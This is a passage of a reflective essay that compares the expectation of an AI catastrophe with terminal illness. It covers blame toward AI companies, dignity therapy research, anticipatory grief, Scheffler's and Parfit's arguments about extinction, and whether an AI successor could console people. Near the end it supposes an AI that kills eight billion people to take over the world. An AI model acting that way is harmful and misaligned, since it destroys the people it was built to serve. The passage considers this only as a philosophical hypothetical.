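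Most of this research tested warnings about dangers that people can reduce, so it provides little evidence about the effect of telling people that everyone will almost certainly die and that no one has a plan. Many people understand Yudkowsky to be saying this. The results on health suggest that such a message would work less well than one that ends with something specific to do. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same high estimate of the danger, adding a realistic request for only one group, and counting how many people in each group take the requested action.

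### Anger and blame

If people could stop an AI catastrophe and do not, someone is to blame. Ruby writes in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* that he brought his daughter into a world that is doomed "because people were incapable of not doing something". The parent of a child with leukaemia may be furious at God or chance but usually has no one to hold responsible for the disease, whereas a parent who expects an AI catastrophe can read interviews in which the chief executives of AI companies explain their plans for next year.

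A terminal illness can involve blame. Asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, the cancer Gould had, and for decades patients have sued the companies that sold it. People often assume that lung cancer patients brought the disease on themselves by smoking, and *Tobacco Use, Stigma, and Coping in Lung Cancer* reports that how patients cope explains part of the link between this stigma and a lower quality of life. But by the time of the diagnosis the exposure is usually over, and blaming the manufacturer will not shrink the tumour. People who blame an AI company are angry about something it is still doing, and enough anger might make it stop.

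ACT UP described itself as "united in anger", and it got results because it directed that anger at particular officials and rules. Anger at AI companies is harder to direct. Many of the people building the systems say they are frightened too, and that they stay because someone more careless would replace them. This excuse is convenient for anyone with a well-paid job, but some of them sincerely believe it, and in individual cases it may be true. Responsibility also extends to investors, governments that want to stay ahead of China, and hundreds of millions of customers.

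People who hate those responsible may be tempted by violence. Ladish says that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out bad plans, and that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Yudkowsky similarly says he would not break his own ethics for a scheme that is going to fail anyway. Both arguments rest partly on consequences, so they might not restrain someone who was sure that a particular attack would succeed. There are also ordinary moral reasons not to hurt people, which apply whatever the chance of success.

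Other people blame themselves. When a reader distressed about climate change wrote to The Nation, the magazine's advice columnist consulted Samuels, who thought the reader sounded cut off and alone, and said it was crucial not to take full responsibility for what people have done to the planet. One person can usually change the risk only slightly, which supports his advice. Someone who could have lowered the risk by one in a million, and did not, has missed a chance to do a lot of good but has not doomed the world. Most patients who blame their cancer on a lack of fighting spirit have even less reason to blame themselves, because fighting spirit probably would not have saved them.

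### How to tell whether influence is real

Campaigners can easily mistake attention for influence. The volunteer who found that politicians became more concerned after a meeting had some evidence of influence, but a vote would be better evidence, especially a vote against the position of the politician's party. ACT UP could point to specific rules that officials had changed and drugs that patients received sooner.

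For AI, the most convincing sign that action can still change the outcome would be a company that maintained a pause after a competitor released a stronger system, and lost customers as a result. An auditor appointed under the White House accord might refuse to approve a model, and the company might then delay it. The US and China might agree on a limit that each could verify. Any of these would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the next company always takes over.

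His claim would be more plausible if OpenAI resumed training with much the same safeguards as before, if the auditors approved everything, or if one company's pause only changed which company was ahead. It would also be more plausible if the best systems were improving as quickly in late 2027 as they were before the pauses, because the pauses would then have delayed individual companies by a few weeks and given humanity hardly any extra time.

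It would help if both sides said in advance what evidence would count against their view. Someone who thinks campaigning works could name the laws or delays they expect within two years, and become less confident if none arrives. Someone who thinks nothing can help could describe what success would look like, so that they would recognise it if it happened.

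## A death that leaves no one to mourn

A woman dying of cancer can usually trust her husband to bring up their son. If AI killed everyone, the husband and son would die too. That would remove much of what consoles a dying person, but also some of what worries them.

### What survivors do

The people who will outlive a patient often provide most of the day-to-day care, such as driving to appointments, giving medicine at night and sitting by the bed. They also give the patient something to do, such as showing them where the insurance papers are and how the boiler works. After the death, they grieve, remember the patient and look after what the patient left them.

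Hospices count this grief as part of their work. In the US, a hospice that takes Medicare patients must offer the family bereavement support for up to a year after the death, though Medicare does not pay separately for it. Support may mean phone calls, a weekly group or sessions with a counsellor. In a 2008 review of 61 controlled studies in *Psychological Bulletin*, Joseph Currier, Robert Neimeyer and Jeffrey Berman found that grief therapy helped a little at first, but people who received it later did no better than those who had not. It helped more when therapists offered it only to people who were struggling badly.

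If everyone died, hospices would have nobody left to support. The other things survivors do would not so clearly be lost, because some of them begin while the patient is still alive.

### Dignity therapy

Dignity therapy is a well-known form of legacy work, created by the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov for people near death. Chochinov and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience*, describe how it works:

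1. A therapist spends about half an hour showing the patient a list of questions. They ask, for example, when the patient felt most alive, what they are proudest of, what they still need to say to the people they love, and what advice might prepare the family for the future.
2. Within a few days, the patient talks about whichever of these matter to them in a recorded conversation of about an hour.
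3. Staff type out the recording and edit it into a clear narrative, which takes about four working days.
4. The therapist reads the whole document aloud so that the patient can correct it.
5. The patient takes the final version and gives it to whomever they choose.

Chochinov and colleagues tested dignity therapy on patients in Canada, the US and Australia whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. They randomly assigned 441 patients to the therapy, to standard palliative care, or to "client-centred care", in which a nurse talked with them about their illness and symptoms but avoided the topics of meaning and legacy. Many patients died or became too ill to continue, and 326 finished.

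The main result was disappointing, as the three groups did not differ significantly in how much their distress changed. Most patients had not been very distressed at the start, so they had little room to improve. But when the researchers asked patients afterwards about their care, those who had dignity therapy were more positive about several things. The table gives average scores for some of the statements patients rated, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement.

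| Statement about the care received | Dignity therapy | Standard palliative care | Client-centred care |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has been helpful to me | 4.23 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| It has helped or will help my family | 3.93 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| It has changed or could change how my family sees or appreciates me | 3.58 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| It has increased my sense of dignity | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| It has helped me to accept the way things are | 3.39 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
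| It has lessened my sense of suffering | 2.86 | 2.70 | 2.77 |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. The first three rows show the largest gaps between dignity therapy and standard care, and two of those rows are about the family. Patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have led them to rate it generously. But patients who received client-centred care had the same number of meetings, of about the same length, so attention alone does not explain why dignity therapy did better.

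Families mostly agree with the patients. In an earlier survey, 78% of relatives told Chochinov's team that the document had comforted them in their grief, and 95% would recommend the therapy. A few relatives in the 2011 trial were unhappy with the document because they thought that it gave a distorted picture of the patient or that the patient had been too ill to answer fully.

Later researchers have disagreed about what else the therapy does. The largest study so far covered 579 older cancer patients at six US sites, according to University of Florida College of Nursing's *UF-led Study Shows Dignity Therapy Comforts Whether Guided by Nurse or Chaplain* (2024). On a dignity scale that runs from 7 to 35, patients who had the therapy ended about 1.8 points higher than those who had usual care, after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start, but they did not feel better prepared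 for death. A pooled analysis of nine trials with 871 patients found less anxiety and depression but no improvement in patients' sense of dignity. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care*, a review of such therapies, describes a trial of 45 patients by Hall and colleagues that also found no improvement in distress about dignity.

Choosing distressed patients may make a benefit easier to find. *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing* reports a trial of 68 patients with significant anxiety or depression. Distress stayed level in the patients who had dignity therapy but rose in the others. These trials are too small and too different from one another to settle whether the therapy helps, but patients in nearly all of them liked it.

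### A legacy with no reader

The letter that Ruby's wife wrote to their daughter is a kind of legacy, but the girl may have only a few years to read it. If everyone dies, nobody will be left for such letters to comfort, so their value depends on how much good they do before then.

Vuksanovic, Green and colleagues came close to testing this in *Dignity Therapy and Life Review for Palliative Care Patients* (2017). They randomly assigned 70 patients to dignity therapy, the same interview without a document at the end, or a waiting list, and 56 finished. Only the patients who received a document straight away gained in generativity, the sense of having something to give the next generation, and ego-integrity, the acceptance of one's life as worthwhile. Patients liked both kinds of session, but neither reduced their distress. The patients on the waiting list showed no significant gain when they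 later had dignity therapy, which makes the first result less convincing.

In a qualitative paper on the same sessions, Vuksanovic, Green and colleagues (2017) also compared what people said. The documents contained more about legacy, hope and fighting spirit, while patients who knew there would be no document talked more about regret, self-blame and unfinished business. These patients may have been more honest because nobody was going to read their words, or they may have missed the chance to turn their regrets into something useful to their children.

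The trial can't show whether the document helped because it existed or because someone would read it after the patient died. But a patient can hand it over at once, and a son can read it that evening and ask about the parts he never knew. The statement about how the family sees the patient describes something that can happen before anyone dies, but the comfort that relatives reported in their grief can come only after the patient's death.

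Chochinov's questions divide in a similar way. A person who expects an AI catastrophe can still say when they felt most alive, or tell a brother that they are sorry. Their hopes for their children would have to fit into a few years, and advice on preparing for the future would be hard to write. Telling someone one's life story may also be enough. CAPC's *Psychotherapy for patients in palliative and hospice care* summarises a review of 27 studies, which found some of the strongest evidence for therapies that help patients recall their lives, but only limited or low-quality evidence for dignity therapy.

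Some people have written for readers they would never meet because they expected everyone they knew to die. In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum organised a secret archive of diaries, posters and testimony, which its members buried in metal boxes and milk cans. The Nazis murdered Ringelblum and nearly all of the others, but searchers dug up one part of the archive in 1946 and builders found another in 1950. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, Greenberg, who founded a website of psychological tools, points out that some people in the past still managed to act when they faced losing everyone they cared about and their whole world. That is encouraging, but the archivists had real readers to write for, outside the ghetto and after the war.

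### Dying together

For Ruby, the prospect is worse because nobody he loves would outlive him, but the thought of dying together can also be a slight relief. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hutchinson (2026) writes that her biggest fear for nearly all her adult life has been her husband dying, and that imagining she would die too eases her sadness a little. This does not help at all when she thinks of their son. "He will be such a wonderful man," she writes, and she can't bear the idea that he might not live to become one.

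When a husband dies, he loses the rest of his life and his wife has to live without him. If they die together, she is spared living without him, but he still loses the rest of his life. A small boy would lose nearly all of his life, including everything his mother was looking forward to on his behalf. She also never expected to be there when he was old, so dying with him does less to spare her the loss of the future she had pictured.

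Terminally ill patients often worry about the people they will leave behind. A 56-year-old woman in Chochinov's trial said she mostly wanted her family to know that she was okay with dying and that "they must move on". A parent who expects everyone to die doesn't need to say this or wonder who will take the children to school. Some older couples hope to die close together so that neither is left behind.

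Unlike most deaths from terminal illness, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to mourn. That is not a reason to think the deaths would be less bad, since there would be no grief only because the people who would have grieved were also killed. A man with no friends or relatives loses as much by dying as anyone else, even though no one mourns him.

An AI catastrophe would prevent grief only if everyone died at about the same time. In the slower catastrophes that some people expect, a mother might bury her husband one year and her son the next before dying herself. People would be mourning almost until the end, with fewer and fewer others to turn to.

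### Symbolic immortality

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb in 1962, tried to explain why dying people care whether something of them will continue. He thought people need a sense of "symbolic immortality", a connection to something that will outlast them, and that they find it in five ways. They may live on through their children and descendants, through their work and its influence on others, through a religious belief in life after death, or as part of a natural world that goes on without them. The fifth way is experiential transcendence, a state so intense, as in prayer, music or love, that a person loses track of time and stops thinking about death.

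Lifton argued in *The Broken Connection* (1979) that nuclear weapons had damaged people's sense of living on after death, even where no bomb had fallen, because nobody could be sure any longer that there would be descendants or readers for their books. The same reasoning applies to AI, since nobody can live on through descendants or work if everyone dies. Religious belief need not suffer, because heaven doesn't depend on anyone remaining on Earth. Whether nature survives depends on how the catastrophe happens. An engineered virus might leave the forests standing, but machines that used up the land and energy might not. Experiential transcendence needs no survivors, and Lifton thought people living under the nuclear threat would turn to it more.

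For most people, being remembered was always a limited consolation. Few of us can name all eight of our great-grandparents, so someone who loses the hope of being remembered may be losing only 60 or 80 years of fading memories. But people can still use the stairs a forgotten carpenter built, and a teacher's pupils may pass on a phrase without knowing where it came from. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has also argued that much of what we do now would seem less worth doing if nobody were going to live after us.

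### Noah mourns in advance

Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought somebody should mourn before it was too late. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him telling people in 1957 to make "Atom" their first thought on waking. He also retold the biblical story of the flood several times, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives one version in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*.

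In this version, Noah is tired of predicting a flood that never comes and that nobody believes in. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have died, and that they are the dead. When they laugh and ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that the flood will kill everyone, including those who would mourn, so he has come to "mourn tomorrow's dead today". He goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark so that his prediction "may become false". Later a roofer joins them.

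Dupuy uses the story to explain why warnings fail. He thinks people often know a disaster is coming but cannot believe what they know. We usually picture the future as branching paths, so a disaster on one of them seems like only one possibility among many. Dupuy proposes that people instead imagine the disaster has already happened and look back at the present from there. Noah gets his neighbours to do this by grieving in front of them.

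Dupuy admits the obvious difficulty that nobody can prevent a disaster that is fixed, so if people do prevent it, it was never fixed. He answers that most of us already think about tragedies in this contradictory way. After a fatal accident, the death can seem to have been bound to happen, though nobody thought so the day before.

The method may work without a new theory of time. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people thought of more reasons for an event when they imagined it as certain than when they imagined it as possible. Some companies now ask staff to suppose that a project has failed and to explain why. Staff can do this without believing that the project will fail, and anyone who comes away convinced that it will has misunderstood the exercise. People who mourn the future risk making the same mistake, with much more at stake.

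Unlike the crowd, Anders's carpenter seems to have understood that an ark could make Noah's claim that nobody will be left to mourn false. It would not stop the flood, but the people aboard could survive to mourn the dead.

Mourning in advance can do only part of what mourning after a death does. A woman can't begin learning to live without her husband while he is alive. But people can say what they admire in each other, as they would at a funeral, while the person they are praising can still hear it. Noah's crowd didn't want to hear themselves mourned, and most people who don't expect an AI catastrophe would feel the same about a friend who grieved for them.

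Noah goes too far when he says that after the flood everything that exists now will never have existed. If a man taught his daughter to swim in 2026, it will always be true that he did, even when nobody is left to remember it.

### Whether grieving early makes later grief lighter

People may be able to finish grieving for someone before that person dies. The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann, who described anticipatory grief in 1944, gave the example of a soldier who came home from the war to find that his wife no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought that she had expected his death for so long, and grieved so thoroughly, that she had already let him go.

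Later studies of people caring for dying relatives give little support to the idea that grieving before a death reduces grief afterwards. In a 2016 review in *Clinical Psychology Review*, Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen and colleagues found that carers who grieved intensely before the death tended to do worse after it. The same team then followed more than 2,000 Danish carers for six months after a death, and those with severe grief beforehand were more likely to have prolonged, disabling grief afterwards. This does not prove that early grief caused the worse outcomes, because people who are very close to the patient, or already depressed, may suffer more at both stages.

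Feeling prepared is different from grieving early, and there is better evidence that it helps. When Randy Hebert and colleagues studied 222 people whose relatives had died with dementia, the 23% who said they had not been prepared for the death had more depression, anxiety and prolonged grief. Preparation includes knowing what the last days will be like and having said goodbye. Palliative care teams can help with both, and may also be able to ease early grief. *Evaluation of outcomes of psychological interventions in terminally ill family caregivers* lists a 2023 trial from Iran in which a version of dignity therapy for families reduced carers' anticipatory grief.

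Someone who expects everyone to die cannot expect grieving now to ease later grief, because no one would survive to mourn. Their grief could help only while they are alive, perhaps by leading them to visit their father more often. But it might also make them withdraw from him, as the soldier's wife did from her husband, and if the catastrophe never came, they would have lost years they could have spent with him.

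### Carers who share the prognosis

A hospice nurse does not expect to die of her patient's illness, so she can stay calm, and the patient can lean on her without guilt. A therapist whose client fears that AI will kill everyone may not have that distance, because if the client is right, the therapist will die too.

Many people who cared for AIDS patients shared their prognosis. In the 1990s, Susan Folkman and colleagues followed 253 men in the San Francisco area who were caring for partners with AIDS. About a third of the carers had HIV themselves, and when the study began no treatment could save them. Many of the men were badly depressed. Yet except in the weeks around the partner's death, they reported good feelings at least as often as bad ones, and nearly all could name something they had recently enjoyed, such as a meal that had turned out well or a friend's phone call. People can evidently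 care for somebody while expecting to die of the same thing. However, the men also had friends, nurses and volunteers who were not infected.

Professionals can find it harder to help people who face the same threat they do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, therapists in New York had to help clients with an event that had frightened the therapists too. Carol Tosone and colleagues call this "shared trauma". They describe therapists who felt closer to their clients but found it harder to keep their own distress out of the conversation. They suggest fairly ordinary remedies, such as supervision, time off and therapy for the therapist.

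The opposite mistake is to treat a client's fear as a symptom of something else. Joanna Macy, who ran workshops on nuclear despair in the late 1970s and 1980s before turning to the environment, wrote about a therapist who told a client upset by the felling of old forests that the bulldozers represented the client's libido. The leaders of Macy's workshops said they were afraid too, rather than acting as healthy experts, and participants spoke about their fear of the bomb before discussing what they could do about it. Therapists in the Climate Psychology Alliance, founded in Britain, similarly hold that distress about the climate can be a reasonable response to a real danger, and that therapists need to face their own feelings about it.

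In 1980, American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The group told governments that medicine would have almost nothing to offer after a nuclear war because the hospitals and the people who worked in them would be gone. Its members kept treating patients, but they also campaigned, because prevention was the only way they could help with this danger. The group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

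In *What AI Has To Do With Death*, Alex Sarkissian draws on his work as a Buddhist chaplain and death doula, someone who gives non-medical support to dying people. He thinks alarm about AI is sane and can move people to act, but easily turns into panic or paralysis. He advises people to keep returning to the fact that nothing lasts, until they can bear it, and to help the person next to them if they can. Chaplains have always known that they will die too, so in his tradition sharing the patient's fate is no obstacle to giving care. But his argument works best for death in general. A chaplain with two small children may find it much harder to sit calmly with a parent who fears that AI will kill their children.

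One reader of Hutchinson's essay, who often felt isolated and hopeless about AI, took some comfort from the thought that all of humanity was in it together. Another wanted someone to fund a counselling service for people who work on AI risk, since many organisations in the field already have generous budgets for staff wellbeing. Its counsellors would not need the danger explained to them, but they would also be more likely to share their clients' forecasts. If all the counsellors were frightened too, they would have trouble noticing when a client's fear had grown beyond the evidence.

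In her Solstice speech, Duleba said that people can hold each other, "taking turns falling apart and being strong". Friends can do this because fear of AI comes and goes, and two people rarely have their worst night at the same time. Most people who expect an AI catastrophe are also healthy enough to support someone else, unlike a patient in the last week of an illness.

### If some people survive

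If the catastrophe left survivors, as many sceptics think even a very bad one would, there would be people to mourn the dead. In 2020, Ashton Verdery and colleagues estimated that each COVID-19 death in the US left about nine people grieving for a grandparent, parent, sibling, spouse or child.

That figure allows a rough estimate of how many people would mourn. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people has nine close relatives and a catastrophe kills people at random. If 10% of people die, the chance that all nine of a survivor's relatives also survived is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. The other 61% of the 7.2 billion survivors, about 4.4 billion people, have lost at least one close relative.

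| Share of people killed | Survivors | Survivors who have lost a close relative | Average number of close relatives each survivor has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.1 |
| 10% | 7.2 billion | 4.4 billion | 0.9 |
| 23% | 6.2 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4 billion | nearly 4 billion | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 8.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | – |

The number of mourners peaks when about 23% of people die, then falls because fewer people remain to mourn. Real families live together and would often die together, so the true numbers would probably be lower. Even so, a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions of survivors who had lost almost everyone they loved, while one that killed everyone would leave no mourners.

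In a catastrophe with survivors, letters and recordings could matter as much as they do after an ordinary death. A child who had lost both parents might treasure a page in her mother's handwriting. But the people who normally comfort the bereaved would be in mourning themselves, and there would be few counsellors. In Hiroshima, Lifton met survivors who had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion because there were too many dead to respond to, and for some the numbness lasted for years. Someone who expects most people to die, but not all, has good reason to leave a letter, though its reader may need a long time before they can bear to read it.

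## The loss of future generations

If AI killed everyone, eight billion people would die and nobody would ever be born again. Some philosophers think that, beyond these deaths, the absence of future generations would be an enormous loss in itself, or that the living depend on successors more than they realise. A dying patient can normally expect humanity to continue, but a person who expects an AI catastrophe cannot. If either view is right, that person has suffered a further loss and may need to reconsider how to spend their remaining years.

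### An asteroid and a world without births

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks people to imagine that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He thinks people would be horrified, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Few would be indifferent because the asteroid could not hurt them, or decide whether to be sorry by weighing the joy that would end against the suffering that would end.

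His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and it is valuable mostly because it would help many people for a long time. The asteroid would prevent both the discovery and the benefits. The same is true of much other science, and of many efforts to reform institutions, put up buildings or protect the environment. Yet researchers who expect to die before anyone finds a cure go on working cheerfully, even though the work would seem pointless to them if everyone else were going to die too.

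The asteroid would also kill the people they love, which is horrifying whether or not humanity survives. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. The infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but people sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive their desire in case the infertility proves temporary. Some people lavish attention on dolls and pets.

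Scheffler does not insist on these details, but he thinks people would stop believing in the value of many activities. These might even include reading a novel or eating an excellent meal, which seem unrelated to the future. He suspects that when we picture a good life, we take for granted that it is part of a longer human history.

He concludes that if people would find the infertile world catastrophic, then in one respect the birth of strangers matters more to them than their own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and governments don't treat this as an emergency. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, but nobody replaces them.

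Someone might object that James's characters are upset only because they grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Another objection is that the youngest would have a selfish reason for despair, since nobody would look after them in old age. Scheffler finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly even if robots could look after them. Both replies rest on what seems plausible to him, which a novel cannot confirm.

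### What a patient can hand on

A scientist dying of cancer can give her notes to a colleague, who may finish the experiment. A man who runs a village choir can ask the best tenor to take over. Successors can also make the future feel less strange. Scheffler says that if people we love will live on, the future becomes more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

An AI catastrophe would kill the people and end the experiment and the choir. For those now living, it would also be worse than either of Scheffler's scenarios. They would lose decades of their own lives as well as the generations after them, and Ruby is grieving for both losses.

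But people who fear an AI catastrophe, unlike Scheffler's characters, don't know that it will happen. Suppose a medical project would save 1,000 lives 30 years from now if humanity survives. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving until then should expect the project to save 500 lives on average, and someone as pessimistic as Ruby should expect it to save 50 to 100. The reason to do the work gets weaker as the danger grows, but it disappears only if extinction is certain.

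### Whether people would recover

*Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the book based on the lectures, includes replies by other philosophers. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Susan Wolf agreed that news of approaching extinction would be disorienting at first, but saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". She thought they could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

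Wolf and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, a character in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. As a boy, Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his lifetime. Wolf thinks he should do the homework in either case.

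Scheffler admits that he cannot really explain why people are untroubled by an end in billions of years when a nearer one would trouble them. He guesses that nobody knows how to think about such long periods. This is a weak point in his argument, because Lewis had used the eventual death of every sun to play down an early end. Wolf can draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If homework is worth doing even though humanity will end one day, then an earlier end takes away the point only of homework whose benefits would have come later.

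In Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston found it understandable that people facing doomsday would lose heart, but he asked whether Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, with each generation relying on the next to make its activities worthwhile. Some generation has to be the last. If its activities are worthless because nobody follows, then the work its parents did for its benefit was worthless too, and so on back to us. This regress can be avoided because some things matter even without successors. Scheffler himself says that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world. A painkiller invented today could therefore do good for the last person alive.

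Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. James's novel is about how people would react, while Wolf is more interested in how they should. Scheffler allows that people who lost confidence in their activities might be making a mistake. He doesn't think cancer researchers would be mistaken, but he is less sure about a historian who gave up studying Bulgarian military history.

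The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that wanting humanity to continue is as unselfish as Scheffler implies. He suggested that natural selection has simply given people that desire. But Scheffler had already pointed out in the lectures that parental love is still love even if biologists can explain its origin. Scheffler also says he would rather die sooner than live on as the last human being, and that this preference isn't altruistic. He mainly claims that people need successors, which could be true of someone quite selfish.

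No one has lived through either scenario, but some groups have lost the future they were preparing for. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". The philosopher Jonathan Lear takes him to mean that the acts that made up a good Crow life, such as preparing for battle, had stopped making sense. Yet Plenty Coups took up farming, defended Crow land in Washington and urged young people to get an education. His life supports Scheffler's view that losing a future can empty the present of meaning, and Wolf's view that people can recover. The comparison is limited, though, because there were still young Crow for him to advise.

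People who expect an AI catastrophe provide another partial test. Ruby and the people Brennan interviewed don't resemble James's characters much, which supports Wolf's view. But most of them think survival is possible, and many spend their days trying to make it more likely, so they have not given up on successors the way people in an infertile world would have to.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. With today's population, that war would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the rest would add 80 million deaths, about a hundredth as many.

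Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. The 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and he thought the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years. Killing the remaining 1% could therefore prevent nearly all of human history.

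Jonathan Schell had made a similar point two years earlier in *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war. He called extinction a "second death" because, after billions of individuals died, the species would die too, and no one who might have been born later would exist. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he wrote. Schell also thought that the prospect of extinction darkens people's lives in the present, an idea Scheffler later developed.

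Günther Anders, who retold the story of Noah, used the phrase before Schell's book appeared. Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Anders applied it to the dead, who he thought would die again when nobody was left to remember them.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths?

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths, pain and terror of going extinct. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because of everything that will never happen.

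The best argument for an equivalence view is that a loss requires someone who loses. A woman who dies at 30 loses decades of life, but someone who is never conceived doesn't exist to lose anything, so parents who stop at two children have not deprived a third. If everyone freely chose to have no children, humanity would die out within about 120 years, and someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in that.

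This does not make an AI catastrophe any less terrible. Torres, who doubts that AI is likely to cause extinction, mostly accepts an equivalence view but calls a violent extinction "absolutely horrendous". Besides killing more than eight billion people, it could cause a kind of despair that other disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. The apathy that Scheffler predicts would also count as harm to people who are still alive.

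People who take a further-loss view often point to the number of possible lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a stable population and an average life of 100 years, about 500 trillion more people would live. Even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count for about 60 times as much as today's eight billion people. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, imagine digital people living throughout space and estimate as many as 10<sup>58</sup> future lives.

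Sums like these will not persuade anyone who doubts that people who never exist can lose anything. A better argument starts from what the living already care about. Scheffler observes that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Someone who loves singing, friendship and jokes wants them to continue after their own death, even without knowing who will be singing. Extinction would end all of these permanently, which on this argument makes it bad even if people who never exist lose nothing.

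Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think a world without people would be better because nobody in it would suffer. Benatar wants humanity to die out by having no children, and he does not think it acceptable to kill people to achieve this.

The dispute between equivalence and further-loss views matters less than it seems for someone deciding how to live, because the lives of people now alive are reason enough to try to prevent extinction. The views can support different choices when preventing extinction competes with other good causes. If future people count for as much as longtermists believe, even a tiny reduction in the risk could outweigh saving millions of people from malaria. Someone with an equivalence view would compare the number of lives each effort saves, and could often choose to fight malaria.

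### What most people think

In a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether ordinary people agree with Parfit. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the participant saw a greater difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second. Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The percentages in the table are rounded.

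| What the catastrophe did | Participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Killed people | 23% |
| Killed zebras | 44% |
| Made people sterile without killing them | 47% |
| Killed people, with a reminder of the long future that survivors could have | 50% |
| Killed people who could otherwise have had a very long future, far better than the present | 77% |

Fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with Parfit when the scenario involved people dying and did not mention the future. The share roughly doubled when everyone became sterile but nobody died, probably because participants were no longer thinking mainly about the victims. This scenario is close to the one in James's novel. The result gives Scheffler limited support, because about half the participants still did not find total sterility uniquely bad, and they were asked how bad it would be, not whether they would lose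 interest in their work. A large majority of people already committed to reducing the risk of extinction agreed with Parfit without any reminder of the future.

In six later studies in the US and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction but saw this as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention should be the top priority.

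People who reason like Parfit may have feelings that don't match their reasoning. The mother who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about her husband and son says that, when she thinks it through, the worst thing about AI is that it could destroy value across the universe for trillions of years, but her feelings keep returning to one little boy. She tries to remember that her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel all its sadness.

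An official planning a country's vaccinations may have to think about millions of strangers and still lie awake over her own child's fever, without being inconsistent. Similarly, a person who feels nothing for 500 trillion possible people need not conclude that they are cold, or that their grief for one child is too narrow.

### AI as a successor

Some people find comfort in the thought that AI might carry something on. One LessWrong contributor described how fear of a universe full of soulless machines had narrowed their life. If every future in which people lose control is worthless, thinking about any of them seems pointless, so a person lives only for the shrinking share of futures in which people keep control. The contributor no longer believed that anyone could know the other futures would be worthless. In their view, the stars would still shine, and whatever came next might be complete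 in its own way.

There are several reasons not to rely on this way of thinking, though it may help someone face the possibility of failure, and nobody can prove that a world run by AI would contain nothing good. The AI might have no experiences, and could then cover the galaxy with machinery that nobody enjoys. Even if it were conscious, it might care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile, and the fact that it had killed eight billion people would be evidence that it was not kind. A dying man may be glad that strangers will enjoy his house, but he would not be if they were killing him to get it. Similarly, the AI's happiness would not make up for the deaths it caused.

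Scheffler considers in a footnote whether a new species of nonhuman persons could replace us. He thinks it might provide some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was connected with ours. He doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, or that people would feel at home in its future. A machine that sang our songs and continued our research might console us more than one whose goals had nothing to do with ours, but it would not replace the people we expected to carry on our work.

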